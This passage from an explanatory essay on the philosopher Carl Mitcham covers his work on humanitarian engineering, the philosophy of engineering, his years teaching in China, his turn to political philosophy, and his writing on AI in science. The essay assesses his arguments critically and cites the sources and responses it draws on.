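Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham thought that researchers might have few real chances to change the course of a technology, and that the method would work best alongside public engagement and other outside pressure. But they also put off the choice of goals, because they thought researchers first had to reach the point where principles made sense to them. They quoted Rip and his colleague Johan Schot's warning that modulation is "an empty phrase" unless somebody specifies the goals. Durbin's old complaint that Mitcham neglected politics applies here too, because by the time researchers can choose a safer solvent for a weapon, someone else has already decided to pay for it.

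Twelve years earlier, Mitcham and Illich had drafted a manifesto urging people to learn to live without design. By 2006, Mitcham was helping designers work more thoughtfully. He still believed in limits, but now wanted engineers to help set them.

### Humanitarian engineering

Mitcham and his colleagues at Mines made a more direct attempt to change what engineers work on. In 2002 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation invited the school to propose a new programme. Joan Gosink, an engineering professor, led the drafting of a plan for undergraduate humanitarian engineering. In *Humanitarian Engineering* (2010), Mitcham and David Muñoz, a mechanical engineer at Mines who had worked extensively in Honduras, admit that the drafters had "only a general idea of what this might be".

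The foundation paid for the plan in 2003, and by 2005 the school had a minor in the subject. Students took three LAIS courses, including an introduction to ethics, and a series of technical courses that ended in a two-semester design project. One project, a water system for a small village in Honduras, won one of 21 awards that UNESCO and the carmaker Daimler gave worldwide for engineering that reduced poverty. Mitcham and Muñoz thought the minor also attracted students, including women, who might not otherwise have considered engineering, though they admitted this was hard to measure.

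The book starts from a common definition of engineering as the art of directing the great sources of power in nature for human use and convenience. The British engineer Thomas Tredgold wrote the original in the 1820s. The definition does not specify whose convenience counts, and in practice engineers mostly serve people and governments that can pay. Mitcham and Muñoz rewrote it so that humanitarian engineers draw on science "with active compassion to meet the basic needs of all", especially the poor and powerless.

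Some colleagues at Mines objected to the name, saying that all engineering benefits people and that calling one kind humanitarian implied the rest was not. Even some teachers in the programme were inclined to count almost any project as humanitarian. The programme's working definition partly addresses this objection by requiring a design to improve the well-being of underserved people directly. A copper mine may eventually help a poor village by making electric wiring cheaper, but engineers don't design it for that purpose. The objectors still had a point about scale, since ordinary power stations and sewers have probably done more for the poor than projects designed out of compassion.

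The programme also brought the old quarrel between engineering and the humanities into committee meetings. Teachers from the humanities and social sciences wanted to go slowly and learn about the communities involved, while engineers wanted to get on with solving the problem. Mitcham and Muñoz report that the two sides described each other as "obstructionist nit-pickers" and "insensitive engineers", but that the disagreements stayed friendly enough to be useful. The group chose to concentrate on crisis prevention and community development, which kept students out of danger and avoided some of the paradoxes of humanitarian intervention. Lucena led a second team, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that developed graduate courses on the ethics of this work.

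### Self-knowledge as a grand challenge

Teaching in three engineering schools persuaded Mitcham that philosophers of technology had written a great deal about machines and their effects but much less about the philosophy of engineering, the study of engineering as a profession and a way of thinking. In a paper on the importance of philosophy to engineering, he argued that engineers who dismiss philosophy misunderstand both their history and their profession. He thought engineering already had a philosophical character, so philosophy could help engineers understand themselves. He added that engineering matters to philosophy too, and that philosophers had neglected it.

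He put the case to a wider audience in the 2014 essay. The US National Academy of Engineering had published a list of 14 "Grand Challenges" for the century, such as affordable solar energy and secure computer networks. Mitcham proposed another, that engineers and everybody else should think critically about how engineering changes the way people live. He called engineers "the unacknowledged legislators of the world", a phrase from the poet Shelley, because their designs shape daily life as much as laws do, yet nobody debates them the way a parliament debates a bill.

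Mitcham wrote that humanities teachers in engineering schools defend their courses in three ways. The first is that the courses teach engineers to write and speak, and the second is that they help engineers understand the societies they work in, including people who resist new technology. Mitcham accepted both arguments but thought they made the humanities into a service department. The third argument, his own, was that engineers are also citizens, friends, lovers and religious believers, and should have the chance to ask what kind of world they want to build. He and Muñoz had used the second kind of argument in 2010, suggesting that training in humanitarian engineering would give global companies employees with more cultural sensitivity.

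Mitcham's best evidence of a gap in engineering education came from the profession's own codes of ethics, which make public safety, health and welfare primary duties. Engineers can specialise in safety engineering, but there is no field of health engineering or welfare engineering. Medical students, by comparison, have to deal with the meaning of health in virtually every course. Mitcham wanted broader curricula and even a BA in engineering, so that students would have time to explore. He said that his own BA had taken seven years and three universities, and that he did not regret it.

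Six readers responded in the *Forum* of *Issues in Science and Technology* (2015), most of them sympathetically. Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology at Delft in the Netherlands, agreed about the need for critical thinking but doubted that the humanities could teach it. He said that philosophers had spent the twentieth century writing mainly for one another and that technology was marginal to their work. He feared the same was true of the other humanities, and thought they faced a grand challenge of their own.

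Mitcham did not reply in the forum, but he had already conceded much of this. In 1994 he had criticised the humanities for knowing so little about engineering, and in the essay he admitted that they had room for improvement. Kroes's objection weakens the practical proposal, because if a school added a semester of philosophy to the degree now, many students would get a course that never mentioned engineered things such as bridges or computers.

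Two other responses concern power. Roel Snieder, a geophysicist at Mines, asked who would bring about the change, since administrators worry about money, technical professors are busy with research, and liberal arts professors lack the influence to do it alone. Deborah Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, pointed out that employers, regulators, markets and the media also shape technology. Self-knowledge would help engineers see what they are doing, but it wouldn't give them control over it. This is a problem for the comparison with legislators, who can vote against a bill and keep their seats until the next election, while an engineer who refuses a project may lose the job to someone else.

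### *Steps toward a Philosophy of Engineering*

Mitcham collected his essays on the subject in *Steps toward a Philosophy of Engineering* (2020). Its later chapters cover engineering and the military, energy policy, and whether the public should take part in technical decisions. In the epilogue, he asks whether engineering can be philosophical.

The historian Cyrus Mody (2021), reviewing the book in *Technology and Culture*, writes that it starts from the claim that engineering is philosophically "inadequate". Every definition of engineering refers in some way to the good of society, but engineers learn almost nothing in their technical training about what that good is or how to contribute to it. Mitcham's remedy is "engineering plus *respicere*", from a Latin verb meaning to look back or have regard for. Engineers would be obliged to take more into account and to acknowledge the limits of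 technical knowledge.

Mody wrote that "no one has done more to put engineering on philosophy's map". He also found the book repetitive, with Tredgold's definition appearing at least six times, and thought some essays changed subject abruptly or ended in puzzling codas. Durbin had criticised *Thinking through Technology* for attempting a synthesis too early, and this time Mitcham promised only steps towards a systematic account of the field.

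Mitcham also claimed that this inadequacy sets engineering apart from other professions. David Goldberg disputed that, and according to Mody, Mitcham presented Goldberg's counterargument generously and mostly deferred to it. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because even if lawyers and accountants also learn too little about the good they are supposed to serve, engineers still need to learn more about theirs.

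Mitcham wrote "What Is Engineering?", the chapter that directly follows the editors' introduction in *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Engineering* (2020), edited by Diane Michelfelder and Neelke Doorn.

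## What took him to China, and what is his role now?

Mitcham first visited China in 1992, while he was at Penn State. He reportedly joined Renmin University of China, in Beijing, in 2015, and probably retired from Mines a few years later. By 2020 he was teaching in China for a semester each year. Some Chinese philosophers were working with a broader idea of engineering, which made it harder to leave out the social purposes that Mitcham thought engineers' training neglected.

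### A broader idea of engineering

In *Philosophy of Engineering, East and West* (2018), Mitcham, Li and colleagues brought together 30 contributions by philosophers, social scientists and engineers from China, Europe, Australia and the United States. The book grew out of a conference at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. One chapter covers Chinese water management, and another follows the political and technical decisions behind a giant forging press in Shanghai. Mitcham wrote a chapter on engineering policy with Zhang Kang, and he is also a co-author of the two interviews with Chinese philosophers that close the book.

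His co-editor Li Bocong is known for replacing Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" with "I create, therefore I am". Kazakova, Wang and Mitcham (2026), in *Perspectives on Modernization*, explain Li's approach by comparing the English and Chinese words for engineering. "Engineering" comes from the Latin for ingenuity, so it suggests a clever individual with a design, while the Chinese word *gongcheng* suggests a project or construction work. Li therefore counts planning, designing, organising, building and using a thing as parts of engineering. On this view, the engineering of a bridge involves the officials who plan the road, the person who draws the bridge, the labourers who pour the concrete and the villagers who cross it.

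This broader definition gave Mitcham something he had been looking for. It makes questions about purpose and responsibility part of engineering, so they don't have to come from a humanities course. But it doesn't determine which purposes are good, and a government could coordinate its planners, builders and users very well and still build a dam in the wrong place.

Kazakova, Wang and Mitcham apply Li's idea to whole countries. They propose treating modernisation as "social engineering", a phrase Western writers mostly use as an accusation. They acknowledge why, citing the political scientist James Scott on the belief that planners can run a society as engineers run a machine. They answer that modernisation needs constant self-correction, with citizens as "co-engineers of their social world". They offer this as a hypothesis about a possible future, not a description of China, where they say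 rapid growth has raised questions about inequality and sustainability.

They do not explain how citizens could stop a project that a one-party state had already decided on. This is a serious gap, because Scott thought grand plans did the most damage where people were too weak to resist them. It also matters because China's Ministry of Education funded Kazakova's and Mitcham's work on the article.

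### Joseph Needham and Yuk Hui

Mitcham also found in China a new way to question Ellul. In his 2021 Ellul Forum essay, "The Question Concerning China", he points out that three influential works appeared in 1954: Ellul's book on technique, Heidegger's essay on technology and the first volume of *Science and Civilization in China* by Joseph Needham, a British biochemist. Needham argued that China had led the world in science and invention from about 500 BCE to 1500 CE, and asked why modern science had nevertheless developed in Europe.

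Ellul had asked whether there could be a civilisation "inclusive of technique", one that contained its technical methods without being ruled by them. Mitcham thinks imperial China was such a civilisation, because for two thousand years its inventions did not seriously disrupt its culture. Serious disruption came from outside, with Western imperialism and a new kind of technology.

Ellul would probably have replied that this does not answer his question. His account already allowed for earlier societies that kept their techniques within limits, and China, which long contained its crafts, fits it well. But China's history doesn't show that any culture can contain modern technology, and Mitcham concedes that all premodern cultures could teach a similar lesson to some extent.

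Mitcham has a better case against Ellul's *The Betrayal of the West*, which credited the West alone with discovering individual freedom and called Chinese and Japanese civilisation "larval or embryonic". He found this arrogant and carelessly written. But he was less careful himself when he answered Ellul's charge that China was a colonial power in Tibet and Xinjiang. He wrote of China's "much smaller alleged colonies", compared them with British India and brought up the CIA's involvement in Tibet. None of this shows Ellul was wrong about Tibet. In the same issue of the Ellul Forum, the critic Alan Jacobs describes the surveillance and re-education camps the Chinese government uses against the Uighurs of Xinjiang.

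Mitcham thinks Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who trained in computer science, was the first to bring Needham, Heidegger and Ellul into one discussion. Hui uses the word "cosmotechnics" for the way a culture, in making things, connects its picture of the universe to its idea of a good life. In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and Zeus punishes him, whereas in Chinese myth, divine or half-divine figures give people their tools without any rebellion.

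In *Varieties of Technological Experience*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology* (2018), Mitcham added an example from the California gold rush. Chinese miners brought a water wheel that one person had to pedal while others panned for gold, and they all shared the profit. He thought individualist Americans found this arrangement difficult. The example shows that a machine may depend on social habits, but miners could have those habits without a different view of the universe. Mitcham also adopted the view that Chinese engineering developed alongside farming and Western engineering alongside the military, although the Great Wall is a major exception.

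In 2017 the French scholar Bruno Latour visited Shanghai and Beijing to ask Chinese colleagues for help in thinking about climate change. Mitcham attended some of the meetings and found them "singularly unsatisfying". Latour's hosts had not prepared the ideas he wanted, and mainly hoped to hear about the theory that had made him famous. Mitcham thought that Latour had not studied China enough beforehand, and that many Chinese intellectuals were in any case more interested in imitating the West.

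### The conversation at Duke Kunshan

In the 2019–20 academic year, Mitcham discussed his experience of China with Tom Wang, a philosopher at Renmin, before an audience at Duke Kunshan University, near Shanghai. Since 2011, Wang had been working with the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong on a Confucian approach to technology. According to Farooqui, in *Philosophy, Ethics, and Technology*, Mitcham traced his interest in the subject to his childhood in Texas, where his father was a mechanical engineer and his uncle a farmer. The uncle once told him that his father's way of life was the future.

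Mitcham said he found it hard not to project his own fantasies or fears onto another culture. He considered Chinese civilisation deeper than American civilisation and said he was still learning from it. He also thought that living in another culture teaches people something about themselves. His own lesson seems to have been mostly about the United States, whose people he described as colonialists who think of themselves as exceptions.

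In the same conversation, Mitcham said he did not trust humanity to manage dangers such as nuclear disaster, pandemics and climate change. Farooqui reports with some surprise that Mitcham saw authoritarian government as the answer. Mitcham said that democracy had failed, and he blamed the widespread denial of climate change and evolution on "stupidity" and "ignorance" in the American population.

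That argument compares a real democracy with an imaginary dictatorship. Voters can be ignorant, but so can rulers, and officials who fear punishment tend to hide bad news from them. Wang himself mentioned China's restrictions on social networks that evening. Mitcham's remark is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 article, which calls for citizens to help correct their governments' plans. He had criticised Illich for praising China naively in the 1970s, and his warning about projecting fantasies seems to apply to his own remark.

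### Four generations and three founding texts

Chinese philosophy of technology also changed how Mitcham told the history of his field. In *La Technique/Technology*, the 2024 lecture he gave in Chicago to Ellul scholars, he divided it into four generations:

- The first appeared in Europe in the 1950s.
- North American philosophers formed the second in the 1970s, when Mitcham and Durbin were organising their society.
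- The third emerged in the Netherlands in the 1990s.
- Since about 2015 the field has been spreading beyond Europe and North America.

He traced the first generation to three texts, each of which began a different way of doing philosophy. The English mathematician Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) represents the analysis of concepts, Heidegger's essay represents phenomenology, the close description of how things appear to us, and Ellul's book represents social theory. Mitcham credited Ellul with bringing the subject down from "the mathematical heaven of Turing and the ontological heaven of Heidegger" to questions about life and morality.

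The scheme omits Kapp, Dessauer, Ortega and Mumford, who had all written on technology before 1950. Mitcham discussed them in *Thinking through Technology* and had done more than almost anyone to make them known. Turing is also an odd choice of founder, because his 1950 paper on whether a digital computer could pass for a person in a written conversation mainly shaped the philosophy of mind. Mitcham stresses that Turing's "machine" is a mathematical object with no physical parts, but that idea comes from a 1936 paper. In 2021 Mitcham had grouped Needham, not Turing, with Heidegger and Ellul. His choice seems to depend on what he wants to explain, which in 2024 included why calculation continues to appeal to philosophers.

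In the same lecture he repeated his complaint that engineering is missing from all of Ellul's work. He considers engineering the source of modern technology's energy, because engineers develop its methods and products. A defender of Ellul could say the omission was deliberate. Ellul criticised historians for equating technique with machines, and putting engineers at the centre could narrow his subject in the same way. Still, a theory of efficient method that omits engineering, the profession most devoted to it, leaves out a great deal of evidence.

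Mitcham also worried that Ellul, who moved between sociology and theology, risked distorting the sociology by giving his final loyalty to faith. Mitcham acknowledged the disagreement at the start so that listeners could discount his proposals accordingly.

### From ethics to political philosophy

In his eighties, Mitcham has turned to politics, which Durbin had found missing from his work. In April 2023 he gave a series of talks in Shanghai on the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and the political philosophers Leo Strauss and Pierre Manent (announced in Fudan University's *Political Philosophy of Technology*, 2023).

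The following month he set out his main idea in Beijing. According to Tsinghua University's *Record of the 54th Tsinghua Lecture on the History of Science* (2023), he began with what Strauss called the theological-political problem, the conflict between reason and religious revelation over how people should be governed. Early modern thinkers such as Hobbes and Spinoza tried to weaken belief in revelation to reduce religious violence, but Strauss thought they never refuted revelation. Mitcham added that modern states have since replaced theology with science and technology, so the old problem has become a "technological-political" one.

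Hu Yilin, a historian of science at Tsinghua, objected that technology has always shaped politics. The heavily armed foot soldiers of ancient Greece, for example, influenced the growth of democracy there. Mitcham replied that modern technology works on a far larger scale and can alter or even destroy the world. This is a fair answer to Hu, since nuclear weapons raise questions about a government's authority that spears did not. The comparison with theology is weaker, because believers look to revelation to learn how they ought to live, and few people look to technology for that guidance.

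Mitcham developed the argument further in October 2024 as a fellow in Aachen. c:o/re's *Political Philosophy of Engineering and Technology* (2024) describes a workshop based on two hypotheses: that ethics is becoming less adequate for thinking critically about technology, and that political philosophers must pay more attention to how engineering affects politics, especially between great powers.

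The case for the second hypothesis starts from the modern liberal state. A political community larger than a city needs roads and communications to hold it together, so engineering made such states possible. These states promised in return to free people from disease and poverty. They therefore have to fund science, share its benefits fairly, and limit the surveillance powers it creates. They also have to defend themselves against other states' weapons. An arms race shows why ethics might fall short. A professional code can help an engineer decide whether to work on a missile, but it doesn't settle what two rival governments should do when each expects the other to build one first.

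Political philosophers also judge governments by ethical standards such as freedom and justice, so moving the discussion from the engineer to the state changes who has to answer the question but doesn't remove the ethics. The first hypothesis works better as a criticism of ethics that concentrates on individual choices and professional duties. Mitcham had called applied ethics "ultimately marginal" in 1995 for much the same reason. Political philosophers may be marginal too, since a government in an arms race has little reason to consult them.

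### Artificial intelligence

Mitcham's fullest statement on artificial intelligence, *Toward Practical Hermeneutics of Fourth Paradigm AI for Science* (Liu and Mitcham, 2024), concerns its use in science. It begins with the computer scientist Jim Gray's claim that science, after experiment, theory and computer simulation, had entered a fourth stage in which researchers searched enormous collections of data for knowledge. One might see AI in this stage as another instrument, like Galileo's telescope, that helps scientists test their theories faster.

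Liu and Mitcham think this view overlooks changes in how scientists work. Researchers increasingly rely on data that others collected, and they have fewer settled ways to judge a dataset than to judge a paper. Automated laboratories can choose and run their own experiments. At the University of Science and Technology of China, for instance, a robotic "AI-Chemist" reads the literature, designs experiments and carries them out. Liu and Mitcham conclude that AI-driven science needs a political philosophy to address who controls the data and who benefits from it.

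The telescope also changed how astronomers worked and what they could see, so changes in working practice do not by themselves set AI apart. The automated laboratory is stronger evidence, because astronomers still had to decide where to point a telescope.

Two years later Mitcham used the technology himself. He, Ping Yan and Luyang Ye edited an issue of the journal Technology and Language (2026) on modernisation outside the West, and they disclosed that ChatGPT and Gemini had helped them draft the introduction. All three had articles in the issue, so they wanted a fourth and "ostensibly neutral" perspective on the contributions. The word "ostensibly" was justified, since one of the articles in the issue argues that large language models reproduce the values of particular cultures.

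### Recognition and present position

The Society for Philosophy and Technology gave Mitcham its lifetime achievement award. He received it in 2021 according to c:o/re, but in 2022 according to *「人文×科技」思想者论坛第八期讲座预告* (2025), a lecture notice from UESTC, a university in Chengdu. In 2021 he also received the American Society for Engineering Education's Sterling Olmsted Award, which, according to St. Petersburg Polytechnic University, recognises contributions to humanistic education in engineering.

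Glen Miller, Helena Jerónimo and Qin Zhu edited a volume in his honour, *Thinking through Science and Technology: Philosophy, Religion, and Politics in an Engineered World* (2023; full title given in Miller, 2024). The main title echoes that of his best-known book. One chapter, *The Development of the Philosophy of Engineering in China* (2023), deals directly with his scholarship.

A second collection about his work, *What Went Wrong with the West* (Checketts, 2026), followed in June 2026. In it, European, American and younger Chinese writers discuss Mitcham's criticism of Western philosophy of technology. Mitcham and the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann each contribute an essay urging Western colleagues to take Chinese philosophy of technology seriously for its own sake.

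Mitcham's title at Renmin varies by source. In March 2020 he signed his *Introduction on the Special Theme "Confucian Philosophy and Technology"* with only his affiliation, the university's School of Philosophy. The programme of the Society for Philosophy and Technology (2021) conference lists him as "International Distinguished Professor". In April 2023 he was "Visiting International Professor", according to Fudan University's *Thoughts on How to Practice Philosophy in a Non-Philosophic World* (2023). The two titles may refer to the same post, since both describe an international professorship in the philosophy of technology.

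His later biographies do not mention Renmin. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), East China Normal University's notice for his June lecture on the "promise and peril" of AI, lists him as an emeritus professor at Mines. The Aachen biography from that October does the same, adding only that he has held visiting positions in Europe and China. The Chengdu notice of June 2025 and his 2026 articles also list only Mines. No statement from 2025 or 2026 makes clear whether the Renmin post continues, though its absence suggests that it has ended. The one position that can be confirmed is at Mines, where he is an emeritus professor in the humanities, arts and social sciences. He continues to publish with Chinese colleagues.
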